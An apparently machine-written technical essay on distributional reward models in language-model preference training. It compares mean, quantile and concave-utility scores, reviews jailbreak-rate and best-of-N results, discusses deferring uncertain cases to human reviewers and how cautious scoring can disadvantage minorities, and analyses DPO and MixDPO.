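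$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid y]\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\mu(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the right-hand side into a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mu(y)/\beta}.$$

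The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which depends only on the mean of the predicted distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the same formula for a population with several types of user, where $\mu(y)$ is the average of their rewards.

If everyone rates response A a 3, and half of people rate response B a 1 and the other half a 5, the means are equal, so training doesn't change how likely one response is relative to the other. If B's mean were 3.1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, training would make B about 2.7 times as likely relative to A, even though nearly half of people would give it the lowest rating. Rewarding the policy with a random draw from the distribution wouldn't help, since the average update would be the same as with the mean and the spread would only add noise.

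A distributional reward model can still produce a different policy if it predicts different means. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of three reward models. Training with the diffusion reward model gave a score of 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for FsfairX and 71.5 for ArmoRM. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. Unless they state otherwise, Wang and colleagues score responses by the mean of the diffusion model's samples, so this improvement presumably comes from better means and isn't evidence that the spread is useful.

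### Scores that take account of the spread

The developer can replace the mean with a score that gives more weight to low ratings. Three common choices are a low quantile, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the average of a concave utility. A utility is concave if each extra point is worth less than the one before. Dorka uses

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda R}\big],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on low ratings. To make this comparable with the other scores, the last column below converts it to the rating that would have the same utility if everyone gave it. All the ratings are invented, and $\lambda$ is 1:

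| Response | Mean | 10% quantile | Mean minus one standard deviation | Concave utility, as a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone gives 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B: half give 1, half give 5 | 3.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| C: 8% give 1, 92% give 4 | 3.76 | 4 | 2.95 | 3.07 |
| D: 90% give 3, 10% give 5 | 3.20 | 3 | 2.60 | 3.09 |

All three alternatives rank B last, but they rank the other responses differently. The 10% quantile of C is 4 because only 8% of people object to it, whereas the 5% quantile would be 1. Subtracting the standard deviation ranks D below A, although nobody rates D lower than A and some people rate it higher. This is a serious flaw in a rule meant to guard against bad responses. The concave utility avoids it because raising anybody's rating raises the score.

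If the predicted distribution is Gaussian, both rules subtract a penalty for spread from the mean. The 1% quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, and the concave utility ranks responses by $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, both rules penalise spread towards high ratings as much as spread towards low ones.

A quantile uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't require the steps on the scale to be equal. But on a five-point scale it can take only five values, so many responses will tie and the policy will get little guidance. The utility depends on the units, so if the developer multiplies every score by ten, $\lambda$ has to be ten times smaller to give the same ranking.

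As with a fixed harm threshold, a developer who chooses $\lambda$ in advance doesn't need the full distribution. They can convert each rating $y$ to $-e^{-\lambda y}$ and train on the converted ratings with squared error.

### Low quantiles and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot that would normally refuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. All the models learned from the HH-RLHF comparisons, with labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both:

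| Training labels and score | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

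Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking by the low quantile instead cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. For a developer choosing between methods, the fairer comparison is with the ordinary model's rate of 25.1%, and 13.4% is still nearly half lower.

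Siththaranjan and colleagues say that using the low quantile reduces jailbreaks without hurting accuracy on harmless prompts. This is true of their categorical model but not their Gaussian model. The categorical model is equally accurate with the mean and the quantile, though two points less accurate than the ordinary model. Switching from the mean to the quantile lowered the Gaussian model's accuracy by two points.

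The experiment suits a cautious rule unusually well because a helpful but harmful response gets high values from helpfulness labels and low values from harmlessness labels, so the bottom of its distribution mostly reflects harm. If the developer knows which question each rater answered, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that many datasets don't record this, and that raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone knowing. The distributional method is most useful in those cases.

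They also didn't train a policy. Picking the better of two existing responses is easier than guiding a policy that can search for responses with mistakenly high scores. The 1% quantile may be easy to exploit, because it depends on the part of the distribution where the model has the least data.

### Training a cautious policy

Dorka fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained two policies from it with his quantile reward model. One policy's reward was the mean of the predicted distribution. The other's was the expected value of the concave utility, which he approximated by applying the utility to each predicted quantile and averaging the results.

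The cautious policy ended with higher predicted quantiles at every plotted level, from 5% to 25%, and a similar mean. Since the mean is roughly the average of all the quantiles, some quantiles above 25% must have been lower. The policy seems to have produced fewer very poor ratings, but also fewer of the most enthusiastic ones.

Dorka concludes that the cautious policy produces fewer extremely poor responses. However, Dorka used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies, so the result mainly shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. If the reward model missed an objection that many people would have, neither the training nor the evaluation would reveal it. To test the claim, people would have to rate responses from both policies, with enough raters per response to measure the share of very low ratings.

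The reward model's design also affects what the policy learns to avoid. The model has no quantiles below 5%, so rarer objections don't affect the utility. The utility penalises the artificial splits that can come from averaging the attributes' quantiles.

### A small penalty when choosing among candidates

In best-of-N selection, a language model generates several responses and the reward model picks one. Wang and colleagues compared picking the response with the highest mean $\mu$ with picking the one with the highest $\mu - 0.4\sigma$. For a Gaussian, $\mu - 0.4\sigma$ is the 34% quantile, so the second rule is far less cautious than the 1% quantile in the jailbreak test.

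The penalty helped in all nine reported settings, but only slightly. On PPE, a benchmark that includes tasks with verifiable answers, the gain was 0.06 points with two candidates and 0.16 with 32. On RMB, the gains ranged from 0.24 to 0.38 points. Many of the settings share the same prompts, so the nine gains are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. Several of the gains are also smaller than the 0.2-point variation between random seeds.

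These benchmarks only count how often the reward model picks the right response. A rule that prevents a few terrible responses could be worth using even if it hardly changes that count, but the experiment doesn't measure how bad the mistakes were.

### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that a score drawn for one is higher than a score drawn for the other. Their measure of uncertainty is

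$$U = 1 - |2p - 1|,$$

which is 0 when one response always wins and 1 when the two are evenly matched. For best-of-N selection, they use the probability that the runner-up's score beats the winner's. They then drop the 30% of cases with the highest uncertainty and measure accuracy on the rest:

| RMB test | All cases | Most certain 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.7% | 72.2% | 6.5 |
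| Harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.2% | 68.2% | 7.0 |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% | 7.3 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 |

The average gain on five PPE tasks was only 2.8 points. It ranged from 1.0 points on programming problems to 6.2 on mathematics.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the full distribution contains information about reliability that the mean doesn't. Comparing their results with those from a model that answers every case can't establish this, because a reward model with a single score could also skip hard cases. Responses with nearly equal means are hard to rank, so it could drop the pairs with the smallest gaps. The gain over that simpler rule would show how much the spread adds.

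A dropped case still needs a decision, and the benefit of passing it to a person depends on how reliable that person is. The figures for helpfulness pairs imply that the reward model was right on about 64% of the pairs it dropped. If reviewers were right on 75% of those pairs, accuracy over all pairs would rise from 80.8% to 84.2%. If they were right on only 60%, it would fall to 79.7%.

A developer can also choose cases for review by comparing costs. Suppose a review costs $1, each bad response that reaches a user costs $20, and reviewers catch every bad response. The developer should review a response if more than 5% of users would probably find it bad. This rule needs an accurate estimate of that share, whereas dropping the least certain 30% only requires the model to put the cases in roughly the right order. Current models are better suited to ordering cases, since they detect disagreement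 only weakly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend reading the responses with the widest predicted spread before deploying a system. Someone who reads fifty of them may notice that raters interpreted an instruction in two different ways, a problem that changing the scoring rule would not fix.

### How caution can hurt minorities

Any rule that penalises spread in the predicted distribution also penalises responses that people disagree about. Dorka presents this as a benefit, because a developer can steer the policy away from responses that some users find excellent and others poor. But users can also disagree about a response because a minority needs it.

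In the grant-advice example, the advice has a mean benefit of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, compared with 0 for leaving it out. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations gives

$$1.2 - 0.4 \times 4.4 = -0.56,$$

so the policy learns to leave the advice out. Any multiple above 0.27 has the same effect. The 10% quantile is −1, which also rules the advice out, and the concave utility keeps it only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.19.

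Making the advice more valuable to the students who need it may not help. If their benefit is $b$ instead of 10, the mean is $0.2b - 0.8$ and the standard deviation is $0.4(b+1)$. With a multiple of 0.5, the score is

$$0.2b - 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4(b+1) = -1,$$

whatever the value of $b$. The advice could pay for the students' entire education without raising its score. With a larger multiple, a larger benefit would lower the score.

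The standard deviation also can't distinguish a minority that gains a lot from one that loses a lot. Suppose another piece of advice benefits 80% of users by 3.4 points and harms the other 20% by 7.6 points. Its mean and standard deviation are again 1.2 and 4.4, so it also scores −0.56. The low quantile separates the two, at −1 for the grant advice and −7.6 for the harmful advice, but it still ranks both below saying nothing.

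A policy that avoids divisive responses will tend to avoid subjects on which people's needs differ, and small or unusual groups will more often be the source of the disagreement. The users who lose out may never find out what the assistant didn't tell them.

### Harms that an average shouldn't excuse

The case for caution is strongest when low ratings reflect serious harm. A high average rating doesn't make an answer about drug doses acceptable if it pleases 95% of readers but would poison the other 5%. Averaging lets other readers' convenience outweigh the injury to those who need protection from the answer.

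The developer can ask raters about harm separately to protect against such harms without penalising all disagreement. A separate question is needed because a single overall score doesn't distinguish harm from dislike. The policy could then maximise mean helpfulness among responses that fewer than, say, 1% of people would call seriously harmful. Mildly inconvenient grant advice would pass this test, while the wrong drug dose would fail it.

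A limit on the share of raters who call an answer seriously harmful lets a small minority block it, so the developer has to decide what counts as harm and whose judgment to use. If 2% of raters call any discussion of contraception seriously harmful, a 1% limit would block accurate medical information about it for everyone. Refusing to answer can also be harmful, so the developer should apply the same test to refusals.

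Sometimes the problem is giving everyone the same response. An admissions assistant could ask whether a student needs help paying for college and give grant information to those who say yes. This uses the disagreement in preferences to find missing context, and the assistant doesn't have to avoid the subject.

### The argument for average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that when one policy has to serve everyone, it should maximise the average reward across users. If a person values two responses at 2 and 1, adding 5 to both values doesn't change which one they choose or how reliably they choose it. Comparisons therefore can't reveal a constant added to all of a user type's rewards, so they reason that a sensible way of combining rewards across types shouldn't depend on it.

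Suppose there are two equally large groups. The first values response X at 2 and response Y at 1, and the second values X at 0 and Y at 3. A rule that protects the worse-off group picks the response whose lower value is higher. The lower values are 0 for X and 1 for Y, so it picks Y. Adding 5 to both of the second group's values changes none of that group's choices, but the lower values become 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the rule picks X. The average value of Y is one point higher than that of X in both cases.

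When the two groups are the same size, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the lower value, so using it fails in the same way. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid the problem. If every person has equal weight, the weighted sum is the average reward.

The proof is a good reason not to apply cautious rules to spreads that a model has learned from comparisons alone. It is a weaker reason when people rate responses on a shared scale. If 1 means "seriously harmful", a developer can't add 5 to somebody's ratings without changing what that person reported. People still use rating scales differently, so the constant never disappears, but clear definitions for each rating make it smaller.

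It is also unclear whether the average measures how strongly people feel. In the model that Shirali and colleagues use, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so consistency determines the size of the reward. The retest figures in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give this some support, since people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. But a wealthy student might always skip the grant advice because the choice is easy. Under the model, that would count as a strong preference, even though the advice would barely inconvenience the student.

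### What the average requires

An ordinary dataset of anonymous comparisons isn't enough to find the policy with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the earlier impossibility result to any preference model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, such as 100, and then add enough indifferent people that the original group makes up 1% of the population. The average reward is unchanged, but 99% of the choices are coin flips. As the multiplier and the share of indifferent people grow, the data become indistinguishable from those of a population with no preferences.

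They focus on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse, treating the policy's own probabilities as a measure of reward. If $w$ is the response a person chose and $l$ is the other one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)},$$

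where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Like an ordinary reward model, DPO ranks responses by Borda count, relative to the reference policy.

This can favour responses that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries both average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons, slightly more than either of the others, so DPO prefers it.

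The developer can do better by recording when two comparisons come from the same person. If 69% of choices favour a response, everyone might lean towards it slightly, or some people might prefer it strongly while others are indifferent. The way one person's choices go together helps to distinguish these cases. Shirali and colleagues use it to estimate $V$, the variance between people in the reward difference, and then correct the predicted share:

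$$\text{predicted share} \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. Suppose the difference is 2 for half of people and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1. They choose the better response 69% of the time. Without the correction, the model infers an average difference of 0.80, and with the correct variance it infers 1.03. The approximation gets worse as people become more divided. If the differences are 3 and −1, it infers 1.4 instead of 1.

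The average reward difference can be learned exactly if every type of user labels every pair. Suppose there are two types, with reward differences of 2 and −1. The chance that both choose the first response is $\sigma(2)\,\sigma(-1) = 0.237$, and the chance that both choose the second is $\sigma(-2)\,\sigma(1) = 0.087$. The ratio of the first chance to the second is $e^1$, where the exponent is the sum of the two differences. A loss that uses only unanimous pairs can therefore recover the sum, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

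Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. This can waste almost all the data. If ten types each independently had an even chance of preferring either response, they would all agree on only 0.2% of pairs. To use all the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more compute and storage.

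If the average is the right target, the final objective should not include the spread. The spread still matters for estimating the average from comparisons, which is the purpose of the variance correction.

### A distribution of preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, put a distribution into policy training itself. In ordinary DPO, $\beta$ determines how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward, and it has the same value for every comparison. MixDPO treats it as a random quantity and learns its distribution along with the policy:

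$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta d)\big].$$

They tried two families of distributions, log-normal and gamma. After training, a language model judged each policy's responses to 425 prompts against those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the share of wins. PRISM is a dataset with many contested topics (not the reward model of the same name), and Community Alignment collects preferences from different cultures:

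| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

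The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO in every row, though only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains, but it also lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF, so Imai and colleagues' claim that modelling preference strength doesn't hurt overall performance isn't true of the gamma version. DPO used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, so some of the gains might come from learning a better average strength.

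MixDPO doesn't represent people who want different things. Since $\beta$ is always positive, everyone in the model prefers the same response and differs only in how reliably they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If 20% of users always choose the grant advice, the model can only represent them as members of the majority who often choose inconsistently.

A wider distribution of strengths can even move the policy further towards the majority. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds of producing that response rather than the other are four times the reference policy's odds. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, the average strength is the same, but the loss is lowest at about ten times the reference odds. Weak preferences pull the predicted share towards 50%, so it takes a larger difference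 from the reference policy to reach 80%.

This also complicates the evidence about minorities. Imai and colleagues measured how much higher a log probability each policy gave to the response people chose than to the one they rejected. With Pythia on PRISM, MixDPO had a larger average margin than DPO when each demographic group counted equally. But a policy that exaggerates every difference would also have larger margins in any group where it already agreed with most people. The share of each group's choices that the policy ranks correctly would be a better test, because exaggeration alone can't increase it.
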